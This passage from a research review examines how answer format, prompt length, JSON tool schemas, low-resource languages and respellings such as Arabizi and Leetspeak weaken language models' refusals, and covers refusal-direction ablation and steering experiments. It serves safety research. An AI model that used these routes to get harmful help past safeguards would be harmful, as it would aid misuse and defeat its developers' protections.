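|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| All five | 94.3 | 99.2 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

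Every model looked safer in the open-ended format than in the multiple-choice one. The gap in sycophancy ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, and these gaps were large enough to change which model ranked first. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring changed too. Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole measurement procedure rather than to changes in how safe the models are.

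Models can hedge in an open-ended reply but not when they answer with a letter, which may explain part of the gap. When Gringras told GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3.2 to commit to an answer on 20 bias cases, 12 of the replies were safe, compared with 15 in multiple choice and 20 in the ordinary open-ended format. This is only suggestive, because the cases were chosen based on their results. Hedging cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap was larger (91.1% against 99.3%) on items where the passage contained the answer.

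As in the WMDP experiment, multiple choice gave the less safe result. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because none of these items required a refusal; a model can resist bias or flattery by choosing the right letter.

### Does picking a letter count as harmful compliance?

Answering a multiple-choice question with only a letter reveals very little. A user who already has four equally plausible answers learns which one is right, which is at most two bits of information, but doesn't get a procedure. Someone who could write the right answer and three convincing wrong ones would probably know the subject already. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count a bare letter as harmful compliance. A letter could still help someone choose between known alternatives, and a series of letters could help more.

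Whether models refuse depends partly on what the answer would provide. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that had refused requests for usable content often answered when asked to explain the topic instead. Answering with a single letter while refusing to write a paragraph could be sensible for the same reason, since the letter provides less. The harm therefore differs somewhat between the two formats, and the fall in refusals overstates how far Llama's decision depends on format alone.

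Llama does not seem to be applying such a policy, though. If it were weighing the harm of each letter, one would expect some internal difference between the questions it usually refuses and those it never refuses. In multiple choice, the activations for both groups lay close to those for harmless text on the refusal direction. It looks as if the question of refusing hardly came up. (The measurement covers one position in the prompt, so the model may have registered the harm elsewhere.)

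A format that suppresses refusal is useful for testing hazardous knowledge, because developers want to know what a model could supply if its safeguards failed, and refusals would obscure this. However, the resulting score is not evidence about the safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats accuracy on WMDP's biology questions as a measure of risk and tests refusal with other benchmarks. All the models it covers beat the human expert baseline of 60.5% on the WMDP questions, but some refused every harmful question in one of the refusal tests, while others refused few in another.

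Refusals can also make a knowledge score misleading. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refused questions counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. On a test of dangerous knowledge, counting refusals as wrong would make the model look less capable than it is. Scoring only the answered questions can also mislead, because they may not be typical of the rest. For its test of knowledge about human pathogens, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) recommends reading both scores alongside the refusal rate.

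OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions because it considered that format harder and more realistic. But a low score on open-ended questions can mean that the model either did not know the answer or refused to give it, so evaluators have to record refusals separately. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend using both formats. Using both still would not make WMDP a good measure of real danger, since it tests general hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

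### Markdown, tables and plain text

There is little direct evidence on whether markdown or tables change whether models refuse harmful requests. The closest controlled comparison, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), uses harmless requests. Eliav generated a reference work about a fictional universe, presented the same facts as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and asked five models questions containing a false premise, such as whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gave 412 thousand.

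The correct response was to reject the premise, but models sometimes declined to answer at all, and no format consistently caused the most refusals. With the longest inputs, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash declined more often when the text was in markdown or prose than when it was plain or in a table. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 27B showed the reverse pattern with shorter inputs.

Differences in length do not explain this ordering. The table version was the longest of the four, with 37% more tokens than plain text, yet Sonnet 5 and Gemini refused less often with it than with markdown or prose. Some layouts may be easier for the models to search. Three out of four of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to simple factual questions about the longest markdown text were replies that there was insufficient information. These are failures to find a fact, which safety training need not have caused.

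These results are weak evidence about how models respond to a harmful request written in markdown. Xiao and colleagues found that asking for a list had a small average effect, which suggests that light formatting matters little, but they changed the layout of the answer, not the input. Heavier structure can matter more. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that formatting tool descriptions as schemas weakened the refusal signal compared with flattened text.

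### The length of the prompt

Longer prompts usually contain more information, so studies of prompt length tend to measure content too. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models would decline requests outside their assigned job. As the researchers added paragraphs to the system prompt, the share of these requests that Qwen-3 30B declined rose from 29.76% to 82.29%. But the added paragraphs also contained more information about the model's job, which is a good reason for it to decline more. In contrast, *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions could make models of various types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often.

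Training data may also make refusal depend on prompt length. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that, in a model trained to refuse political requests, controlling the length of the training prompts raised refusals at every prompt length. The gain was largest for short prompts and narrowed above 15 words, where the original data already had better coverage. This fits the explanation that safety training misses some kinds of request, in this case short ones.

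*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that models rarely refused outright on clinical cases, whether short or long, so length made little difference to refusal. The models made many more errors on the long cases, but those were probably harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

### The length of the context

Researchers can lengthen the context without changing the request by adding irrelevant text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens after tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use tools. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to the main text. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested.

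Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it did not become more useful for harmful tasks. With 200,000 extra tokens, its score fell to zero even on harmless tasks, so it had largely stopped working. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also halved. Some of its additional refusals may reflect confusion, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. Adding the same padding to harmless tasks can help separate changes in safety behavior from a general loss of ability, which is not possible from refusal rates alone.

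Eliav's false-premise questions show how much input length can affect refusal when no harm is involved. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model declined to answer, averaged over the four formats, for inputs of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Three of the models could not process the two longest inputs.

| Model | 2k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
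| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

The questions differed between lengths, but the rise also appeared in a fixed set of 20 that Eliav repeated at every length. Declining is an error here because the text contained the information needed to correct the user, although declining is often better than guessing when a model cannot find a fact.

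Older models had their own problems with long inputs. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Claude 3 Sonnet increasingly refused to answer factual questions because of supposed copyright concerns, and Gemini 1.5 Pro triggered oversensitive safety filters.

### The length of the answer

Few studies have directly tested whether telling a model to answer briefly changes how often it refuses. Studies of brevity have mostly measured accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) used instructions that cut the median reply of large models from 197 tokens to 78, but it did not measure refusals. DIGIT reported that the testing company Giskard found that requests for concise answers made models up to 20% worse at resisting hallucination. Neither result shows whether asking for a short answer makes a model more likely to help with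 something harmful.

It is unclear whether asking for brevity should make refusals more or less common. A refusal is already short, so the request gives the model no reason to avoid one. But a brief answer contains less detail, so a model whose refusals depend on how harmful the answer would be might reasonably answer more often. Requiring a single letter is an extreme brevity instruction, but it also limits the model to four replies, and that limit may be what matters. Asking the WMDP questions in open-ended form with a one-sentence limit would separate the effect of brevity from the effect of restricting the choice of replies.

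A limit on output tokens differs from an instruction to be brief because, unless the prompt mentions the limit, it cuts off the reply without changing how it begins. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reported that two small Gemma models refused none of 75 biology prompts when replies were capped at 80 tokens. With longer replies, Gemma 2 2B also refused none, but Gemma 4 E2B refused 65. Gemma 4 E2B's drop from 65 refusals to none therefore probably comes from how the judge labelled incomplete replies, and it is not good evidence that the model became more willing to answer.

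The length of refusals in the training data does not seem to matter much. When Kim and Kim shortened their training rationales to one sentence, false refusals changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

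## Why do models refuse less when they write code or call tools?

In three small open models, describing tools in JSON weakens the internal signal for refusal, even when the words in the descriptions are nonsense. This partly explains why models often use tools to carry out requests that they refuse in a chat. The evidence is much weaker for writing code than for tools.

### Writing a program or explaining one

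Coding models refuse to explain harmful techniques more often than they refuse to write harmful programs. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) report that the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across thirteen coding models. The figures come from their own benchmark, which was unpublished at the time.

Requests for code and requests for explanations differ in content as well as format. Young and Moody (2026) point out in *Code as a Weapon* that a harmful program may run as written, while a reader still has to turn an explanation into something that works. But this difference can't justify the lower refusal rate for code, because a model that weighed the harm would refuse the program more often than the explanation.

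The choice of topics may explain some of the difference in refusal rates. The benchmark used requests from a collection that Young and Moody (2026) describe in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. All 388 requests for explanations came from AdvBench, while the 1,554 requests for code came from four test sets. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests in particular. A better test would ask each model for both an explanation and a program on every topic.

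Code in the request, as opposed to the answer, can make refusal more likely. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 19 models to build agents, which can act through tools such as a code interpreter. They gave the agents the same risky operations, such as deleting a sensitive file, either as code or in ordinary language. The agents rejected code more often than requests in ordinary language, and Python more often than Bash. These models are now old, but the result suggests that code does not always weaken refusal.

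The surrounding code may also affect whether a model refuses. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to add a common security flaw to safe Python code. The 7B model refused about 73% of the requests when the code was a long web application, but about 5% when it was a short snippet. The 3B model refused almost none of the requests for either kind of code, and the 14B model refused them all.

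The researchers suggest that long applications look more like the harmful examples in safety training. However, the 20 applications and 50 snippets came from different datasets and differ in more than length. The applications had several web routes, such as pages for registering and logging in, which might make the damage from a flaw more obvious. Shortening the same application in stages would show whether length itself matters.

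### From chatbot to agent

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed structure, which the surrounding software reads and executes. The prompt therefore has to describe each tool. Developers usually do this with a schema, a JSON object that gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments.

*Tool Specifications Matter* tested whether these descriptions affect refusal. It took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tasks for agents, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make each one harmless with as few changes as possible. All 400 pairs were checked by hand. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot, with only its default system prompt and the request, but only 3% as an agent.

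The chatbot may have refused some requests because it had no tools to carry them out, such as sending an email or changing a record, rather than for safety reasons. Measurements of the model's activations help separate these two causes because they compare harmful requests with harmless ones that call for similar actions.

The researchers computed a refusal direction from 70% of the pairs in chatbot form, then projected the remaining requests onto it to give each one a score. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

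$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The researchers kept the direction fixed and added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time. The table gives the results for three models and for three further tests.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
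|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chatbot with padding | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent with tool descriptions in flat text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent with scrambled words in the JSON | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

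In every model, adding the tool descriptions lowered the AUROC by more than the first two additions combined. The descriptions always came last, so the experiment can't show whether they would have had the same effect without the instructions before them.

Tool descriptions also make the prompt longer. To test whether length was responsible, the researchers padded the chatbot prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the agent prompt. The padding made little difference in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen it accounted for about 0.03 of a total fall of 0.115, so length may have contributed a little there.

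### JSON or meaning?

A tool description could weaken the refusal signal because of what it tells the model or because of how it is laid out. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the JSON as flat text that kept the tool's name, purpose and arguments. They illustrate the change with a harmless weather tool. A similar tool looks like this in JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "weather_lookup",
  "description": "Report current conditions in one place.",
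  "parameters": {
    "place": {"type": "string"},
    "scale": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The flat version is:

```text
weather_lookup(place, scale)
Report current conditions in one place.
place: where to check
scale: Celsius or Fahrenheit
```

In a separate test, they kept the JSON but replaced the words in the names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length, so the model could see that it had tools but not what they did.

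The layout of the tool descriptions mattered much more than their meaning. Flattening the descriptions raised Llama's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.885, close to its level without tools, while scrambling the words raised it only to 0.776. The pattern was similar in Mistral, and in Qwen scrambling made the separation slightly worse.

This is unusually good evidence that format affects refusal, because the user's request and the available tools stayed the same. But flattening removed several things at once, including the brackets, the nesting, the argument types and the markers for required arguments, so it is unclear which of them matters. The comparison also measured the internal signal rather than refusals, so it can't show how much of the fall from 58% to 3% came from the JSON.

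The researchers' weather example also shows how hard it is to change only the layout. As in the version above, the flat text explains what each argument means, but the JSON doesn't. The example may be abbreviated, but if the real conversions also added explanations, those could account for part of the improvement.

### The schema direction

The researchers then measured how JSON changes the model's activations. For each request, they subtracted the activation with flat descriptions from the activation with JSON descriptions, and averaged the differences over all requests of one kind:

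$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{\ell,i}^{\text{JSON}} - h_{\ell,i}^{\text{flat}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $n$ is the number of harmful or harmless requests, and $h_{\ell,i}$ is the activation for request $i$ at the last token of the prompt. They call the result the schema direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the schema direction for harmful requests had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction at every layer, so JSON moved these requests away from refusal. For harmless requests, the similarity was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones. JSON therefore tended to bring the two kinds of request closer together, and this effect persisted after the model produced the first token of its reply.

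To find out whether this shift affects behaviour, the researchers reversed it. They left the JSON in the prompt and subtracted a multiple of the schema direction from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its reply:

$$h' = h - \alpha \hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the schema direction for harmful requests, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with each outcome.

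| Outcome | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 8$ | $\alpha = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5.0 | 47.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful tool call | 95.0 | 45.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Unusable output | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 100.0 |

At a strength of 4, the model refused almost half of the harmful requests instead of one in twenty. Because the researchers changed only the activations, this is evidence of a causal effect. At higher strengths, harmful calls became rare mainly because the model stopped producing usable output.

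The steering test is weaker evidence about JSON than it appears. The schema direction points away from refusal, so subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal, and earlier work had already shown that such a push makes models refuse. The test didn't include a random direction for comparison. It also left out harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the model became better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse any request.

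### How much does the weaker signal explain?

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and a version with tools. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval. When given tools, the models made unsafe calls on between 9.8% (Command R 7B) and 51.9% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they refused in chat.

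The tool versions named specific tools, so their wording differed from that of the chat versions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same prompts with and without tools, and describes a similar shift in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. However, it counts only tool calls as violations, and a model without tools can't make any.

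Gupta and colleagues found that in four of the five models, activations lay less far along the refusal direction when tools were present. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, which still made unsafe calls for 22.9% of the requests it had refused in chat. The researchers then restored the refusal signal for each request to its level in the chat version. This stopped 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma-3-27B, but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most of the cases where it stopped an unsafe call, the model called no tool at all. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

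On this evidence, a weaker refusal signal explains a minority of the unsafe calls in most models. But the researchers may not have found the right signal in every model. When they removed their direction from Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B in ordinary chats, refusals became more common, though removing a refusal direction should make them less common. If the researchers had identified the signal more accurately, restoring it might have stopped more calls.

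When Gupta and colleagues steered models towards refusal, they found no steering strength that stopped nearly all unsafe calls without also stopping much of the harmless tool use or making the output incoherent. This makes it more important to know how the steering in *Tool Specifications Matter* would have affected harmless requests.

### Are schemas a cue to act?

*Tool Specifications Matter* suggests that models learn to treat schemas as a cue to act. During training on tool use, a model repeatedly sees a schema followed by a tool call. The JSON may then trigger the habit of calling a tool before the model can refuse, much as the instruction to give only a letter seems to trigger the habit of choosing an answer.

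Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm and moved the models from chat to tool use in stages. First they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. Next they supplied the tools but instructed the model to answer in prose. Finally they instructed it to act. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model refused, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

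| Model | Chat | Agent prompt only | Tools, answer in prose | Tools, act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
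| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Encouraging the models to act as agents had no consistent effect, but supplying tools reduced refusal in all eight models. When tools were available, the researchers counted a model as complying if it called a function that the harmful task needed. Llama-3.1-8B made such calls in many of the tasks even though it was told to answer in prose. The tool descriptions seem to have triggered a habit of calling functions.

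Giving the model a tool also indicates that the harmful action is now possible, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the schema's format from the effect of having the tool. The scrambled descriptions help to separate them, because the refusal signal stayed weak even when the tool was nonsense and offered no recognisable way to do harm.

When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, so the models had not simply stopped detecting harm. But the harm signal had to be stronger than without tools before the models refused, and the difference was greatest for requests where that signal was weakest.

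A lack of safety training with tools could produce the same results. If developers teach refusal mostly in chats and tool use mostly on harmless tasks, a model may develop a strong habit of acting when it sees a tool schema and get little practice at refusing in that setting. Both explanations could be true, and distinguishing them would require changing the training data. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments cannot show which stage of training causes the gap.

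One experiment suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat partly carries over to tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with a tool that fetched a web page. They trained some of the models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no examples of tool use. In the three cases where a trained model still used the tool for harmless requests, it made fewer calls for harmful ones, though it still made some.

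Even so, a model can call a tool and write a refusal in the same response. Nawal and colleagues found written refusals alongside 33.6% of the calls they recorded for harmful requests. Fetching a page is not harmful in itself, so a model could reasonably read it first and then decline to help. But averaged over the seven models, 74.5% of the calls for harmful requests ended in a harmful answer.

The content of the request still affected whether these models called the tool. All seven fetched the page at least 95% of the time when the user asked for a summary, but between 7.8% and 89.9% of the time when the user asked for something harmful. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the harmful topic.

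Mistral-7B rarely called the tool to fetch the page for harmful requests, but when it didn't, it still gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. Counting only tool calls would make the model look much safer than it was.

### Larger agents

Larger models also refuse less when they have tools, but the drop can be small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven image-reading models on harmful requests about pictures, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. Tools raised the share of requests that each model failed to refuse by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The share rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

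The tools were harmless and the user wanted a written answer either way. Any harm came from the answer, so this comparison is fairer than one between a written answer and a harmful action. That may also be why refusals dropped less than in the other studies, although the models and requests were different too.

Takehi and colleagues offer two explanations that don't involve schemas. The harmful request may get buried under the tools' output, or the model may concentrate on describing that output instead of considering safety. They support the first explanation with the finding that failures to refuse were more common after more tool calls. But a model that is going to refuse has little reason to call a tool, so the decision to refuse or comply may affect the number of calls instead of the other way around. Their better evidence is that repeating the request and image just before the final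 answer reduced failures by 7.6%.

They also replaced the zoom tool with one that just returned the original picture, and the models failed to refuse almost exactly as often, so what the tool revealed was not the main problem. This result is compatible with tool descriptions reducing refusals, since they are in the prompt before the model makes any calls. Burying the request under later text could add to that effect.

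In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and four other large models on requests in settings such as finance and healthcare, many of them in the style of a jailbreak. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other models avoided them in 21% to 33%. Instructions to check that each action was authorised raised these rates for all six models, to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Because all the models had tools throughout, these figures don't show how much the tools reduced refusal.

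The researchers attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools, since it made no calls in 74% of the neutral runs. But a successful refusal would also involve no tool call. Checking whether Claude readily used the same tools for legitimate requests would better distinguish tool avoidance from refusal.

All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and also refused in writing. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals accompanied a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text after the last tool call, so a model may sometimes have fetched private records and then declined to reveal them. Declining at that point keeps the records from the user, but it would not undo a call that sent money or deleted a file.

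The evidence that JSON itself is responsible is much weaker for larger models. The only comparison comes from tests of SafeKeep, a safeguard in *Tool Specifications Matter* that has the model judge each request before acting. When that judgement used flat descriptions instead of JSON, refusals of harmful tasks rose by nine percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Flash but fell by nine points in GPT-5.4-mini.

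## Does refusal carry over between languages and scripts?

Refusal carries over fairly well between widely used languages, but much less well to languages with little training text and to unusual spellings. Many studies make the problem look worse than it is because they count every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance. For example, when a harmful request in Arabic is written in Latin letters, small open models mostly stop refusing, but most of their replies are about something else.

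### Low-resource languages

In an early study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of a set of requests in English but to nearly half of them in some low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). In other low-resource languages, many of its replies were unclear. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that people could bypass a model's safeguards by accident, just by writing in their own language.

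The gap is still large in small open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Khmer. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

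Large proprietary models vary more. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a West African language with about two million speakers. These figures are rough because it used only 14 prompts per language. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview replied harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that break the rules, with minimal differences between seven languages. Switching to Chinese also rarely increased harmful replies in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

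In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten large models on disguised harmful requests written for ten countries. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 34.5% for the American requests, in English, and 57.0% for the Emirati ones, in Arabic. Between the same two sets, ASR rose from 40.4% to 63.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 4.0% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.4's ASR was lower in Turkish than in English. The requests also involved different local crimes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

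False refusals also vary by language, though they are rare on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English, German or Spanish. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of questions across nine languages.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found strong evidence that models use one internal signal for refusal across languages rather than a separate one for each. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, computed a refusal direction from the English versions, and removed it while models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more even in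 languages where the models normally refused. Adding a direction reduced compliance, and in Gemma-2-9B compliance fell to zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Three models already complied with 56.6% to 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B only reduced its compliance from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues think refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, but models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups form tighter and more distinct clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. The score doesn't explain which languages are vulnerable, because German scored lower than Yoruba, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9%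 in Yoruba.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after removing the direction from each language.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
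|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model refused so little in Bashkir and Tajik that there was not much refusal left to remove. Ivanova therefore calculated what share of the remaining refusals each removal eliminated:

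$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{base}}$ is the compliance rate before the removal and $c_{\text{post}}$ is the rate after it. Removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made refusals in Bashkir more common.

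Ivanova concludes that transfer is graded, and that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses do not work reliably in any language. The table supports a gradient, but directions from these languages could still reduce refusals. For example, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, eliminating about 63% of refusals.

Weak directions from Bashkir and Tajik are partly to be expected, because a refusal direction is supposed to capture what changes when the model is about to refuse, and Qwen refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik. The choice of layer may also matter, since the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer Ivanova used but more similar to it in later layers. Ivanova also counted every reply other than a refusal as compliance, so the 92% compliance rate for Tajik may include many replies that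 gave no harmful help.

### The same request in different letters

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how large this last problem can be. It tested ten open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, in three languages, each written two ways. The Arabic requests were in Arabic script and Arabizi, an informal spelling in Latin letters and numerals that is common online. The Hindi requests were in Devanagari, the usual script, and ITRANS, which converts Devanagari to Latin characters by fixed rules. The English requests were in ordinary spelling and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits.

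Using three pairs helps rule out some explanations. A model might handle Arabizi badly because it saw too little of it in training, but it could in principle work out ITRANS from the conversion rules, and Leetspeak is still English.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the 12,000 replies into four groups. The table gives the percentage in each group, averaged over the ten models. "On topic" means the model addressed the request without refusing, whether or not the content was harmful.

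| Reply | Arabic script | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | Ordinary English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
| On topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| Unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Refusals were 68 percentage points lower in Arabizi than in Arabic script, but on-topic replies did not increase. On-topic replies rose by about three points in Hindi and fell in English. Counting every non-refusal as a success would give an attack success rate of about 75% for Arabizi, although only 5% of the replies addressed the request.

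Many on-topic replies, such as safety warnings, were also harmless. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found specific and usable harmful content in 116 of the 548 on-topic replies, or 1.0% of all replies. No model exceeded 4.5% in any new spelling, compared with a maximum of 5.0% in the ordinary ones. These replies stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut some off before they became harmful. With a limit of 256 tokens, five of the models still gave specific harmful content in at most 4.0% of replies in any new spelling, though 256 tokens is also short for a set of instructions.

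### Can the models read the new spelling?

The models may have replied off-topic simply because they couldn't read the requests. A model that refuses a request has probably read it, but a model can also read a request without refusing it. Bin Safi therefore tested comprehension in two ways that don't depend on whether the model refuses.

One test asked models to convert respelled requests back into their usual script, and a program compared the results with the correct text. When the requests were respelled in ITRANS, five of six models produced a recognisable version of more than 97% of them. The standard was lenient, requiring a character similarity of only 0.5 to the correct text, but the average similarity for each of these five models was between 0.77 and 0.93.

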